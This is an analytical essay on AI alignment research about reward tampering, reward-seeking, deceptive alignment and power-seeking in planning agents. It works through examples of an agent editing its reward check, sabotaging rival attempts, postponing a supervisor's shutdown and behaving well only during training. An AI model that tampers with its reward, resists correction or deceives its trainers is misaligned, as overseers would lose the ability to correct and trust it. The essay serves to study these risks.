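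Branwen's claim is about that limit, which no actual program comes close to. He suggests an explanation of this kind for some attacks on strong Go programs. The attacker seems to delay the collapse until the network no longer detects a problem, and the search may then never examine the moves that would reveal it. In such positions, the program loses because it relies on its learned estimate. That is still an estimate of winning, so it would be odd to say that AlphaZero has a quite different goal. It would be more accurate to say that it maximizes a learned approximation of reward, which search partly corrects.

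Another reason AlphaZero is weak evidence about reward-seeking is that its model contains the board and the rules of the game, but not the computer that records who won. Even an unlimited search would not find a way to alter that record, because no sequence of moves in the model does so. An explicit model makes reward the agent's goal only if the planner scores its predictions by reward. The agent can plan to tamper with the reward only if the model also includes the process that produces it.

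### Reward tampering

Tom Everitt and co-authors formalized this dependence in their work on *reward tampering*, in which an agent interferes with the process that produces its reward instead of doing what the reward was meant to encourage. They treat the reward function as part of the environment, so that the agent's actions can change it. Let $\Theta_k$ stand for the reward function in force at step $k$. At the present step $t$, a planner that cares about the rewards it will actually receive chooses actions to maximize

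$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{k>t} R(s_k;\, \Theta_k)\Big],$$

where $R(s_k; \Theta_k)$ is the score that the function in force at step $k$ gives to the state at that step. The alternative is to score every predicted state by the reward function as it is now:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{k>t} R(s_k;\, \Theta_t)\Big].$$

The only difference is the subscript on $\Theta$. Suppose the disk-space agent's check returns 1 if at least 20% of the disk is free and 0 otherwise, and that the agent could edit the check to always return 100. For simplicity, only the final state earns a score.

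| Plan | Score by the future function | Score by the present function |
|---|---|---|
| Compress the logs | 1 | 1 |
| Edit the check and leave the disk full | 100 | 0 |

Both planners predict the same consequences. The one that uses the future function edits the check, and the one that uses the present function compresses the logs, because editing the check would not free any disk space.

Everitt and his co-authors analyse such cases with causal influence diagrams, which represent decisions, facts about the world and rewards as points joined by arrows. If a chain of arrows leads from the agent's action through the reward function to the quantity the agent maximizes, the agent may have an incentive to change that function. Scoring outcomes by the present reward function breaks this chain, because later changes to the function can no longer affect the score directly.

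The agent can still be unsafe in other ways. If the planner takes into account that its later choices will follow whatever function is then in force, it has a reason to keep the current function. It might then resist a legitimate correction, for example when the developers notice that the check rewards deleting backups. A planner that does not take this into account has no incentive to change the function or protect it. An agent can also falsify the function's input without changing the function. If the check reads a report of free space, the agent could write a false report, and the original function would give it a 1.

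Ordinary training on task success corresponds to the first formula. The trainer runs the check at the end of an attempt, after any edits, so an attempt that tampers successfully gets the full reward. GRPO would then make every token of that attempt more likely. But the diagrams describe the incentives of an agent that already maximizes a given quantity, so they do not predict whether a trained network will maximize anything, or which quantity it will maximize. Turner and Branwen disagree about this question.

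### An agent that investigates its reward

Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne tried to fill this gap in 2022 by deriving tampering from assumptions about a very advanced agent. Their first assumption, quoted by cfoster0 in *All of cfoster0's Comments + Replies* on the Alignment Forum, is that such an agent will generate hypotheses about how its unknown environment works at least as well as a human. These include hypotheses about where its reward comes from. The disk-space agent might consider that it gets reward when the disk has free space, or that it gets reward when the check records a 1, since both hypotheses fit all its past experience.

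The argument then assumes that the agent plans rationally under uncertainty and understands when information is worth giving up some reward. It also assumes that the agent has no strong built-in bias towards the hypothesis its developers intended, and that testing the two hypotheses sacrifices little reward. If the agent considers them equally likely, a test loses 0.1 points, and control of the record would bring 10 extra points if the record is what matters, the expected benefit of the test is $0.5 \times 10 - 0.1 = 4.9$ points. The agent makes the check record a 1 on a full disk, observes whether reward follows, and acts on what it learns. Finally, the argument assumes that an agent with a rich enough range of actions can probably gain control of its reward, and that a sufficiently advanced one can probably defeat people who try to stop it.

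The commenter cfoster0 accepted that such an agent could form the relevant hypotheses but doubted that it would act on them. A monk, for example, can work out that narcotics would feel intensely rewarding and still not want any. Cohen replied that his assumption concerns what the agent *will* do, and that this assumption entails deliberately modelling the origin of reward. He also denied that the agent must ultimately desire reward. An agent that plays video games satisfies the assumptions if it refines its idea of success according to the reward it observes and then pursues success, whatever its deeper reason for doing so.

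This reply shows that the argument depends on the premise that the agent treats observed reward as evidence about what it should pursue. A network that receives its past rewards as input and has learned to use them could do this even with frozen weights. The disk-space agent, however, usually receives no reward while it works. The check runs after it has finished, the result changes the weights, and the next attempt starts with an empty history, so the agent could make a test succeed without ever learning that it had. The premise is more plausible for agents that see their scores and try again, or that have read enough about their own training to infer how scoring works. The argument also requires planning and knowledge of the scorer, but an agent could have both and, like the monk, leave the scorer alone.

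### Gaming a task and seeking reward

Language models have often exploited flaws in their tasks, for example by writing the expected answers to unit tests (small automatic checks of a program) directly into the code. Many people took this as evidence against Turner's argument. He has since replied that "reward hacking" covers two kinds of behaviour. In *specification gaming*, the agent earns reward through an unintended solution, such as writing in the test answers. In *reward optimization*, it tries to raise the reward signal for its own sake, for example by rewriting the function that calculates the reward. His essay was about reward optimization, and he regards nearly everything observed so far as specification gaming.

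As evidence, Turner cites an experiment at Anthropic in which researchers trained a version of Claude on a series of tasks it could game, from simple flattery to more blatant cheating, then gave it a chance to modify its own reward function. It did so in fewer than one in 500 of about 33,000 trials. The low rate counts against the view that reinforcement learning reliably produces reward optimizers. But an agent might want reward and still fail to recognize the opportunity, or hold back because it expects the developers to notice. The training also never included modifying the reward function, so the few cases that occurred show that a habit of exploiting tasks can extend that far.

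Turner has also withdrawn an earlier argument that an agent would learn to care about its task before it knew anything about reward, as children come to care about their friends long before they learn about dopamine. A language model has read about reward before its reinforcement learning begins, so training could strengthen thoughts about reward from the start. He now considers reward optimization more likely than he did in 2022, partly because models have also read that clever AI systems pursue reward. He still predicts that standard training won't produce reward optimization unless someone asks for it.

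Reward tampering can be hard to distinguish from specification gaming. In one case raised in response, a model told to make a program run faster overwrote the timer so that it showed zero. If the timer is part of the reward function, the model tampered with the function. If the function only reads the timer, the model falsified an input, which is closer to specification gaming. Everitt and his co-authors count both as reward tampering, but under Turner's distinction the classification depends on what the model was trying to achieve. It may have been aiming for a low number on the timer because it understood that as the task.

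Reading the reasoning text does not settle whether the agent ultimately wants reward either. Turner notes that "to get higher reward, I should do X" could express such a desire, but that the model might also be using "reward" loosely to mean doing well, repeating a phrase common in text about AI, or treating reward as a means to something else. The edits that test whether a forecast affects a choice could help. For example, a developer could truthfully tell the agent that the check is broken and will record 0 whatever happens. An agent that wanted only a recorded 1 would have no reason to compress the logs.

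### Motives close to reward-seeking

An agent could also pursue something very close to reward. *Fitness-Seekers*, an essay from the AI safety research organization Redwood Research, describes several motives that would do well in training because an agent with any of them aims to be reinforced, or aims at something that leads almost directly to reinforcement. A *reward-on-the-episode seeker* wants a high reward for the current episode. A *return-on-the-action seeker* wants the action it is taking now to receive as much credit as possible. A *deployment influence seeker* wants to be the system that developers select and use, and will give up reward if necessary.

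Training often cannot distinguish these motives. If a language-model agent receives a single reward at the end, every action gets the same credit, so an agent seeking return on the action behaves the same way as one seeking reward for the episode. Details of the algorithm can create other incentives. GRPO scores each attempt relative to the rest of its group, so training could favour an agent that found a way to sabotage the other attempts. In the earlier group with rewards 1, 0, 0, 1, each success had an advantage of $+1$. If the agent in the first attempt could make the fourth fail, the first attempt's advantage would rise to about 1.73 with no improvement in its work.

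Redwood Research proposes *honest tests* for agents that seek reward. Developers truthfully offer the agent control of its training in an isolated environment and observe whether it sets its reward to the maximum. An agent that cares only about present reward should accept, even if this makes the developers less likely to deploy it. The test works only if the agent believes the offer, and training against failures could teach it to disbelieve the offer. The test would also miss an agent that seeks influence, which would decline the reward to stay in use. Removing every agent that visibly seeks reward could therefore leave agents whose motives are harder to detect.

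According to Redwood Research, some current models show signs of variants of reward-seeking. Redwood's category is broader than Turner's, which weakens this as evidence against him. It includes agents that aim to perform well by the training criteria, whereas Turner requires a preference for the reward signal over the completed task. An agent that tampers with tests because it wants to pass them could be a reward-seeker in Redwood's sense but a specification gamer in Turner's. Reward-seeking in the broader sense also does not require planning at every step. An agent might take certain actions from habit, having earlier worked out or learned by reinforcement that they earn credit.

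### The definition that each argument needs

Turner's argument relies only partly on training being "model-free". The term means that the training algorithm, unlike value iteration and AIXI, has no component that predicts future states and scores them by reward. The disk-space agent's training is model-free in this sense, which the explicit-model definition captures. Turner's conclusion about the trained agent also depends on the claim that rewarded attempts mostly contain computations about the task and that training strengthens those computations. The truth of this claim doesn't depend on how "model-based" is defined. Pretraining weakens the claim for language models, as Turner now accepts, because the network already has computations about reward when reinforcement learning begins.

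The opposing arguments need the planning definition, together with a premise about what the planner maximizes.

| Argument | Definition | Further premise |
|---|---|---|
| Reward only strengthens what came before it | Explicit-model, for the training algorithm | Rewarded attempts contain mainly thoughts about the task |
| Model-free training can produce an agent that maximizes reward | Planning | The agent scores its predictions by reward |
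| A planner will change its reward function | Planning | It scores futures by the function that will then be in force |
| A very advanced agent will take control of its reward | Planning, with accurate predictions about the scorer | It treats observed reward as evidence about its goal |

Under the predictive definition, language models are model-based even before training on feedback, but none of these arguments can rely on that definition. If the disk-space agent knew how the check works, it could tamper with the check, but it could equally notice that the check is faulty and tell the developer.

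A developer can test the missing premise by setting up the choice in Turner's definition. On one copy of the server, the agent can make the check record 1 for a full disk by changing a single line. On another, the check will record 0 however much space the agent frees. The agent learns these facts from the files it reads, and its instructions state clearly that the user needs the space. If it regularly edits the first check and does nothing on the second server, reward or something close to it is guiding the agent, whether it plans or acts from habit. If it frees the space on both, it has behaved as though it cares about the disk, although an agent that wanted to stay in use might do the same.

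## Arguments that planning agents will deceive or seek power

An agent that wants to stay in use could clear every disk perfectly and still be dangerous, because it would behave well only while doing so served that aim. Several arguments conclude that capable agents will deceive people in this way or try to gain power over them. These arguments start from different premises about the agent, although people often treat them as one argument about agents that plan. One set of theorems assumes nothing about how the agent reaches its choices.

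### Planning with an understanding of power

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) examines the argument that AI systems will permanently disempower humanity by 2070. Carlsmith put the probability at about 5% and raised it to more than 10% a year later. The argument concerns systems with three properties. They outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as hacking or scientific research. They engage in *agentic planning*, which means they use models of the world to form and carry out plans that serve their objectives. They have *strategic awareness*, which means those models represent fairly accurately what would follow from gaining or keeping power. For example, such a system could predict about as well as a person could what would happen if it tried to stop people from turning it off.

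Carlsmith's definition resembles the explicit-model definition but doesn't require any particular algorithm or form of representation. A system qualifies if what it does is "close enough" to choosing actions by their predicted outcomes that we can predict its behaviour by assuming it chooses them this way. MuZero and AlphaZero qualify, but thermostats and forest fires don't. Carlsmith leaves open whether AlphaStar, which plays the video game StarCraft with long and flexible strategies, qualifies, because it isn't clear how far it represents the long-term consequences of its actions. A language model that writes an excellent business plan on request doesn't qualify unless it produces the plan in order to choose outputs that promote its own objectives.

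An agent that meets the planning definition therefore satisfies Carlsmith's premise, provided that its predictions cover the effects of having power. Meeting the predictive definition isn't enough, because Carlsmith says that even a language model with sophisticated knowledge of the world would have to use that knowledge in making plans. His "close enough" standard may admit something slightly weaker, an agent that reliably behaves as a planner would. Such an agent would have to pass the changed-outcome test across a very wide range of changes.

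Carlsmith then links planning to power-seeking through the *instrumental convergence* hypothesis. It holds that if an agent plans in pursuit of a problematic objective, we should by default expect it to seek power in ways its designers didn't intend on at least some inputs, because power helps with almost any objective. He uses an electrical grid to illustrate the difference between misbehaviour and power-seeking. A system that sends electricity only to town A during storms, when it should also supply town B, causes limited harm. A system that hacks into more computers to work out how to supply town A, or stops engineers from disconnecting it, is much more dangerous.

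Carlsmith accepts that it might be possible to train a system that plans well but never considers plans that involve gaining power, and says this would be very good news. But he suspects that producing an agent that understands what power would do for it and consistently ignores this is a "delicate dance". He also isn't reassured by the fact that most people aren't especially power-hungry. Few people try to found a billion-dollar company, since the effort rarely pays off, but most would cross the street to collect a billion-dollar cheque.

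He also says this step is one of the places where the argument is most likely to mislead, because someone could show that an agent plans in a weak sense and then draw conclusions that require a strong one. For example, the disk-space agent meets the planning definition if its forecast about the build affects its choice between the cache and the logs. That doesn't mean it would notice that controlling the backup server would help with its task, or work out how to gain control.

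In a footnote, Carlsmith gives a version of the argument that doesn't mention planning. If a system brings about a certain outcome in a wide range of complex circumstances, and we expect this behaviour to carry over to a new circumstance where power would promote the outcome, we should expect the system to seek power there. OpenAI's hide-and-seek experiment is a small example of such behaviour. The hiders received reward only for staying out of sight, but they learned to move blocks and ramps and lock them in place so that the seekers couldn't use them. Carlsmith says it is unclear how much planning these agents did. The version without planning depends entirely on how the behaviour generalises, and he considers it weaker when training has penalised visible power-seeking.

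### Learned optimisers

The argument that made deceptive AI a standard topic of alignment research relies on a stricter premise. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) call a system an *optimiser* if it searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score highly on an explicitly represented objective. A trained network that does this is a *mesa-optimiser*. Its objective can differ from the one used to train it, because training selects networks only by their performance on the training tasks.

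Behaviour can't show whether a system is an optimiser in this sense. A bottle cap reliably keeps water in a bottle, but its designer did the search that led to it. An accurate model isn't enough to make a system an optimiser either. A system that meets the planning definition does search, because comparing several plans by their predicted consequences is a search over plans. However, the definition doesn't require an objective that an engineer could find inside the network. An agent that rejects a route because it hits a wall has evaluated the route, but may not represent a score. The weakest sufficient condition for being an optimiser is therefore to meet the planning definition and also represent an objective.

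Hubinger and colleagues give a simple model of when training would favour search. They measure effort in bits, where each bit halves the set of remaining candidates. Training has $P$ bits to spend. It can spend them on tuning the network's habits, or spend $f(x)$ of them on making a network that performs $x$ bits of search each time it acts. If the environment contains $N$ kinds of situation and each needs a completely different policy, the tuning has to cover all of them, so the total effort that benefits any one situation is

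$$\frac{P - f(x)}{N} + x.$$

Let $P = 100$ and $f(x) = x^2$. With two kinds of situation, the best choice is $x = 1$, which gives 50.5 bits, hardly more than the 50 from habits alone. With twenty kinds, the best choice is $x = 10$, which gives 10 bits, twice the 5 from habits alone. Search is therefore more useful in varied environments, because a network can apply all of its search to the situation it faces.

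The model from Hubinger and colleagues assumes that each situation needs a completely different policy. The disk-space agent faces a different server in every task, but listing the largest directories is a good first command on almost all of them, so this variety may favour search less than the model implies. Hubinger and colleagues call it a toy model and describe other influences in both directions. A penalty on computing time favours habits worked out in advance, whereas a preference for short programs favours search, because a general method for solving mazes is shorter than a list of turns for one long maze. Memory also favours search, because the network can store intermediate results and continue from them.

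### When deception would pay

Hubinger and colleagues worry most about *deceptive alignment*, in which a mesa-optimiser behaves well during training to protect its own objective. In their example, a robot moves on a small grid for five episodes. Training rewards it for reaching corner A, but its own objective is to reach corner B in as many episodes as possible. Training can modify the robot only after the first two episodes.

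If the robot goes to B in the first episode, training changes its objective and it goes to A from then on, so it reaches B once. If it goes to A in the first two episodes, training doesn't change its objective, and it can reach B in the remaining three. A robot that knows this will go to A twice and then to B three times, so during training it behaves exactly like a robot whose objective is to reach A.

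The strategy also makes sense only if the robot's objective extends beyond the next update to its weights. If the objective covered only the present episode, the robot would have no reason to give up B now for the sake of later visits. The robot must also know that training selects it for reaching A, and it must expect the threat of modification to end.

A language model has probably read enough about training to learn the second fact. The first condition, an objective that lasts across training updates, is less likely to hold for the disk-space agent, because each of its training attempts starts with an empty history and earns a separate reward. Hubinger and colleagues say it isn't clear when training would favour such objectives, but they find it most plausible where good performance requires them, for instance because actions permanently affect later episodes. None of the definitions of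 "model-based" includes this condition, so proving that the agent plans would not settle the argument's main premise.

The same paper acknowledges in a footnote that search may be neither necessary nor sufficient for an agent to pursue an unsafe objective coherently. An agent without search might be just as dangerous, but Hubinger and colleagues' argument would not apply to it.

### Theorems about what agents choose

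In 2021, Alex Turner and co-authors proved results about power-seeking in finite Markov decision processes. For most ways of assigning rewards to states, the optimal policy keeps the agent alive and its options open. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) summarises and extends these results.

In a small example, the delivery robot can either enter a cupboard that locks behind it or take a corridor that leads to three offices, and it will stay in whichever of the four rooms it ends up in. There are 24 ways to assign the rewards 1, 2, 3 and 4 to the rooms, one to each. The best room is an office in 18 of these arrangements and the cupboard in 6, so taking the corridor is optimal in three times as many arrangements as entering the cupboard.

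The general statement compares two sets of possible futures. Let $F_{\text{small}}$ contain the future in the cupboard and $F_{\text{large}}$ the futures in the three offices. For a reward function $\mathbf{r}$, the quantity $p_{\max}(F \mid \mathbf{r})$ is 1 if the set $F$ contains an optimal future and 0 otherwise. Under certain conditions on the environment,

$$p_{\max}(F_{\text{large}} \mid \mathbf{r}) \;\ge_{\text{most}}\; p_{\max}(F_{\text{small}} \mid \mathbf{r}),$$

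where the subscript means that the inequality holds for most rearrangements of the rewards. Being switched off resembles the cupboard, because an agent that is off can reach few other states.

This calculation doesn't depend on how the robot finds the best room. The robot could search, look up a stored value or read the answer from a card that an engineer wrote. The theorem therefore doesn't require the agent to be model-based under any definition. It assumes that the agent chooses optimally, which real agents seldom do.

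*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* relaxes this requirement. Roughly, a decision-maker is *retargetable* if changing one of its parameters, such as its reward function, leads it to choose different outcomes. Suppose the robot goes to the best room with probability 0.6 and otherwise picks one of the four rooms at random. When the best room is an office, it takes the corridor with probability $0.6 + 0.4 \times 0.75 = 0.9$. When the best room is the cupboard, that probability falls to 0.3. The robot is far from optimal, but it still favours the corridor in 18 of the 24 arrangements. The theorem doesn't apply to a robot that enters the cupboard whatever the rewards are, because that robot isn't retargetable.

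These results concern how many reward functions make power-seeking optimal, but developers don't choose reward functions at random. If a developer deliberately gives the cupboard the highest reward, the optimal robot enters it, even though it would go elsewhere under most rearrangements of the rewards. The theorems show that power-seeking doesn't require an unusual objective, but they don't give the probability that a particular training run will produce it.

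Turner's *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) applies the result to trained policies only "insofar as learned policies optimize the reward function they were trained on". This condition is compatible with his claim that trained agents do not pursue reward, because a policy can choose whatever scores highest without representing the score, as the robot with the card does. The condition can fail in unfamiliar situations, where a policy that pursues something correlated with reward may stop scoring well. The theorem then gives no direct prediction about the trained reward function, though it could still apply to whatever parameter now directs the policy's choices.

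### Long-term planning agents as a legal category

In *Regulating advanced artificial agents*, Cohen, Kolt and colleagues (2024) base a proposal for regulation on a related argument. They are concerned that an agent has an incentive to deceive people and escape their control if this would secure its reward. They argue that the same incentive arises for *long-term planning agents* more generally, and that testing a sufficiently capable one probably wouldn't reveal it. They would therefore bar developers from building such agents and strictly control the resources needed to build them. A 2024 notice with the same title, from the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) in Berkeley, summarises the problem as AI systems "that cannot be safely tested".

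This category appears to cover agents that developers train without a transition model. Cohen and colleagues say that the incentive arises "not only for RL agents" but for long-term planning agents more generally, treating reinforcement-learning agents as the familiar case of a wider class. They make no exception there for policy-gradient methods. A reading that covered only agents with an explicit model would exclude most of the language-model agents that companies train by reinforcement learning, and developers could easily evade it.

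It is harder to say what qualifies an agent as a planner. A regulator could include any agent that developers train by rewarding results over a long period. This would be fairly easy to check and wouldn't require any of the definitions of "model-based". A regulator could instead ask whether the trained agent compares the long-term consequences of its plans, which is the planning definition with a long horizon. This test seems to fit the category's name better, but it would require the kind of evidence that researchers have so far obtained mainly for small networks and simple games.

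Meeting either test isn't enough to show that an agent will deceive or seek power. An agent that developers rewarded for long-term results might have learned habits that never involve deception. An agent that plans over months might plan for something other than its reward. A rule can reasonably cover harmless agents as a precaution, but an agent's being in the category isn't evidence that it has an incentive to deceive or seek power.

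### A policy compiled from a planner

We can test how much each argument depends on planning by considering an agent that makes the same choices without planning. A planner that manages servers might simulate several alternatives before every command, compare the predicted results and run the best one. Its developers could record its choices in millions of familiar situations and train a second network to reproduce them in a single step, without search or a transition model. In familiar situations, the two agents would issue the same commands, much as MuZero kept most of its strength when researchers switched off its search.

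Suppose that, in a situation new to both agents, a supervising program will stop each agent at midnight, before it can finish clearing the disk, and each agent has permission to edit the schedule. The planner's only objective is free space. It predicts that the disk will stay full if the program stops it, so it postpones the stop.

The copy's behaviour depends on how its training generalises. If the planner's records contain thousands of cases in which it removed locks, ended stuck processes and rescheduled jobs that were in its way, the copy may treat the supervising program as another obstacle. If the records contain nothing similar, it may continue compressing files until midnight. The copy could do either even if it matches the planner perfectly in familiar situations.

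Carlsmith's argument therefore applies to the copy only where the compiled choices generalise. His "close enough" standard would count the copy as a planner if it kept behaving like one when new opportunities for power appeared. If the copy resembles the planner only on the training data, predictions based on the planner's objective fail outside that data. The footnote version of his argument has the same limit because it assumes that the behaviour carries over.

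Hubinger and colleagues' argument doesn't apply to the copy, because the copy contains no search and need not represent an objective, so it isn't a mesa-optimiser. It could still deceive people if it had learned deceptive behaviour from the original. For example, the original might be the robot on the grid that goes to A during training and to B afterwards. A copy trained on all five episodes could learn to go to A whenever it detects signs of training and to B otherwise, without representing the robot's reason for switching. A copy trained on only the first two episodes would learn only to go to A. It would keep going to A after training, so its makers would have removed the deception by accident.

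The power-seeking theorems still apply to the copy in familiar situations, where it makes the same choices as the planner. If the planner's choices were optimal for some reward function, so are the copy's. A finished copy with fixed weights and no instructions has no parameter that could change its goal, so the retargetability theorem applies to the whole process that produces the copy, in which a planner with a different objective would yield a different copy. If the copy takes its goal from a prompt, the prompt is the parameter. The theorem then holds to the extent that the copy responds correctly to new goals, which again depends on how well it generalises.

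The copy could fall outside both readings of the category in the proposal by Cohen and colleagues, because its developers trained it to imitate and it doesn't plan. But in familiar situations it would reproduce whatever the original had learned to do to people. A sensible rule would have to include copies of regulated agents, since a developer could otherwise build the planner privately and release only the copy.

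### Stored solutions

Many people suspect that language models are more like the copy than the planner. Beren Millidge develops this idea in *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization*, an essay written at the AI safety company Conjecture. A *direct* optimiser works out a solution to each problem as it arises. An *amortised* optimiser has learned a mapping from problems to solutions and applies it. The name comes from accounting, because the large amount of computation needed to learn the mapping is spread over many uses that each need little.

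The difference lies in when the maximisation happens. If $\hat{U}(s,a)$ is the agent's prediction of how good action $a$ would be in situation $s$, a direct optimiser computes

$$a^* = \arg\max_a \hat{U}(s,a)$$

afresh in each situation. An amortised optimiser starts from examples $(s_i, a_i)$ of situations and good actions. Training finds the weights $\phi$ that make the errors $L$ of a function $f_\phi$ on those examples as small as possible:

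$$\phi^* = \arg\min_\phi \sum_i L\big(f_\phi(s_i),\, a_i\big).$$

In a new situation, the agent just evaluates $f_{\phi^*}(s)$. Millidge also counts policy-gradient training as amortised, although this training has to estimate which actions are good without a set of correct answers.

A commenter on the LessWrong copy of the essay, *deconfusing direct vs amortised optimization*, gives a practical example. Developers with a program that scores answers can have a language model write many answers and keep the highest-scoring one, which is direct optimisation. They can also use the scores to train the model until its first answer is usually good, which is amortised optimisation. If one answer in ten is good and the program reliably recognises good answers, writing ten and keeping the best yields a good answer about 65% of the time, since $1 - 0.9^{10} \approx 0.65$. The trained model might do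 as well with one answer, but developers can't improve that answer just by waiting longer.

Millidge thinks direct and amortised optimisers differ in safety. Given enough computing time, a direct optimiser can arrive at behaviour it has never shown before. For example, a chess program that uses direct optimisation needs only the rules and a great deal of search to find moves that nobody has played. An amortised player would need to train on millions of games, and its behaviour in unfamiliar positions would depend on how well its network generalised. Its behaviour should therefore stay closer to what it did in training, and sudden jumps in ability should be less likely. On this view, arguments about relentless planners apply to direct optimisers, while most modern machine learning is amortised. Millidge expects advanced systems to combine both, as people do, with the amortised part dominant.

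The objection is strong against Hubinger and colleagues' premise about search, but weaker against the other arguments, because behaviour close to the training data isn't necessarily safe. One commenter points out that any behaviour can be described as modelling some distribution. If exploration during training reveals that disabling a monitor brings reward, a policy can store that solution as easily as any other.

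Abram Demski's *Selection vs Control* also weakens the link between search and danger. It distinguishes *selection*, which tries out many options, evaluates them and outputs one, from *control*, which acts in the world as events unfold and gets only one path through them. A chess program is a controller that uses selection to choose its moves, but a guided missile may not use selection at all. If a missile flies at 300 metres per second and its target is 900 metres away, crossing its path at 50 metres per second, the missile needs about three seconds to reach it and so aims roughly 150 metres ahead. The missile has a definite objective and uses a model of the target's motion, but it calculates a single course without comparing alternatives.

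The missile is model-based under the explicit-model definition. It doesn't meet the planning definition, at least if that requires considering more than one course of action, and it isn't an optimiser in Hubinger and colleagues' sense. Demski concludes that a powerful controller without search might be severely misaligned but wouldn't explicitly plan a treacherous turn. He adds that nobody understands such systems well enough to be confident. An agent without search can still do great harm by pursuing a bad objective, but waiting for the right moment to betray its developers seems to require some way to represent that moment in advance, unless the agent has copied the behaviour.

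### Reasoning text and long tasks

Millidge doubts that networks contain powerful planners because a language model does a fixed amount of computation for each token, with no loop in which to explore a tree. He makes an exception for planning that spans many tokens, because the model can write down an intermediate result, read it back and continue. He therefore describes reasoning text as a very basic form of direct optimisation. One commenter replies that nobody knows what search requires, and that a network without loops might search internally. Another answers that heuristics alone could produce behaviour that looks goal-directed.

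Developers have made much more use of this exception since then. Kimi k1.5 (2025) learned to search in its reasoning text, and such text strongly influenced the moves of the grid-world agent that Okcu and colleagues tested in 2026. Such a model makes part of its choice at the moment of decision instead of simply retrieving a stored answer. But its habits of proposing and checking come from training, and the same grid-world agent sometimes walked into walls it had correctly described. The evidence supports a hybrid of the kind Millidge expected, in which stored habits direct a fairly weak search.

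Long tasks are harder to complete with stored solutions alone. If each command can have three importantly different results, a task of twenty commands has $3^{20}$ possible histories, or about 3.5 billion. No training run could cover them all, so the agent has to handle histories it has never seen. This doesn't prove that it plans, because it could respond only to the present state, as a thermostat responds to the current temperature. For example, an agent could complete a very long task by repeatedly checking how much space is free and compressing another file if there isn't enough.

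Planning becomes the better explanation when a task requires steps that look useless or counterproductive until much later, and when the agent finds suitable steps in an environment whose rules differ from those in training. The experiments on reasoning text mostly used mathematics problems and small grid worlds, so they provide little evidence about plans that extend over hundreds of commands. It is reasonable to expect that some of the disk-space agent's decisions involve planning, but premature to conclude that it has a strategy for the whole task, let alone for its own future.

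Regulators may not have to wait for this evidence. *Position* (2025) argues that AI agents should be regulated according to the sequences of actions they take autonomously. It focuses on long-term planning agents whose abilities come largely from computation at the time of use, which rules based on the amount of computation used in training could miss. Counting autonomous actions measures how much an agent can do before anyone intervenes, though not whether it plans, and this matters as much for a compiled policy as for a planner.

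### Goals, horizons and permissions

Under any of these arguments, even a perfect planner is dangerous only if it has a harmful goal. Suppose the disk-space agent can delete all the old logs, which frees 40 gigabytes, or compress them, which frees 25. Either would satisfy the user, but deletion has a 10% chance of destroying records that an auditor will need. An agent that scores plans only by gigabytes freed will choose deletion. A more cautious agent also subtracts 1,000 points multiplied by the probability of permanent loss. With accurate predictions, it scores deletion at $40 - 100 = -60$ and compression at 25, so it compresses the logs. If it wrongly estimates the risk at 1%, it scores deletion at $40 - 10 = 30$ and deletes them.

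| What the agent scores | Believes the risk is 10% (correct) | Believes the risk is 1% (wrong) |
|---|---|---|
| Free space only | Deletes | Deletes |
| Free space minus a penalty for loss | Compresses | Deletes |

Both agents plan in the same way, but the accurate model makes the cautious agent safer and doesn't affect the careless one. A more capable planner could also find that asking the user takes a minute and removes the risk. Better prediction and planning make an agent more effective at whatever its plans are scored on, which can include avoiding damage.

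How far ahead the agent's goal extends also matters. Suppose the agent finds a password that would let it claim space on a shared backup server. Claiming the space takes six commands and would save two on every later task, so it saves commands overall only after more than three later tasks. An agent whose goal ends with the present task has no reason to claim it. Carlsmith observes that short-term objectives seem to encourage power-seeking in fewer situations, and his definition of agentic planning deliberately leaves the length of the objective open. A single task can last for months, though, and a goal limited to such a task is not short-term.

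An agent must also be able to act on its plan. Carlsmith allows that a system that only answers questions can be an agentic planner. If the disk-space agent could read the server's files but not change them, its predictions and goal might be the same, but it could do harm only by persuading someone to run a command. Permissions aren't part of any definition of "model-based", although they are often the easiest thing for a developer to change.

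For the disk-space agent, the arguments come out as follows.

| Argument | Premise about the agent | Weakest sufficient definition | Verdict on the disk-space agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith: planners with bad objectives seek power | It plans with a model that covers the effects of power | Planning, with predictions about power | It may plan some commands; no sign of a bad objective or of plans for power |
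| Hubinger and colleagues: a learned optimiser may pursue the wrong objective | It searches internally and represents an objective | Planning, plus a represented objective | Possible, but nobody has identified such an objective |
| Hubinger and colleagues: a learned optimiser may deceive its trainers | It also has an objective that outlasts training updates and expects training to end | Planning, plus those conditions | Unsupported; its training rewards each attempt separately |
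| *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* | Its choices are optimal, or follow a parameter that can redirect them | None | Applies as far as its choices track its reward or instructions and power would help |
| Cohen and colleagues: bar capable long-term planning agents | It plans over a long period, or developers trained it for long-term results | Planning with a long horizon; none if training decides | Training without a transition model doesn't exempt it, but its short task probably does |

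## Arguments that explicit models make agents easier to oversee

Some researchers think planning could make agents safer. If an agent uses a separate model to make predictions and finishes its plan before acting, people can read the plan, check the predictions, and stop the agent if necessary. If a policy instead turns observations straight into commands, people have nothing to check until the command appears.

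This argument depends on three properties, and a design can have any of them without the others. The overseer needs a separable model, which predicts the result of any action without the agent taking it. The overseer must be able to read the agent's candidate plans before the agent carries one out. The overseer must also be able to edit the objective or constraint that ranks the plans, without retraining the agent.

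### Constraints inside the planner

In a position paper, the deep-learning researcher Yann LeCun (2022) proposes an agent that learns a predictive world model and plans with it. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* divides the design into six modules, and slides by LeCun (2023) describe their functions. Perception estimates the current state of the world, the world model predicts future states, and the cost module computes the "discomfort" of each predicted state. The actor searches for the best sequence of actions. A short-term memory stores past states with their costs, and a configurator prepares the other modules for the task.

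According to *Safety Implications of LeCun’s path to machine intelligence*, an essay by Ivan Vendrov, LeCun suggests that the configurator might only adjust the weights of a few basic drives, because this would make the agent easier to control. In that case, the actor's problem is roughly to find the actions that minimise

$$\sum_{k=1}^{n} \sum_i w_i\, c_i(\hat s_k), \qquad \hat s_{k+1} = f(\hat s_k, a_k),$$

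where $f$ is the world model, $\hat s_k$ a predicted state, $c_i$ one of the costs and $w_i$ its weight. Some of the costs would be safety guardrails.

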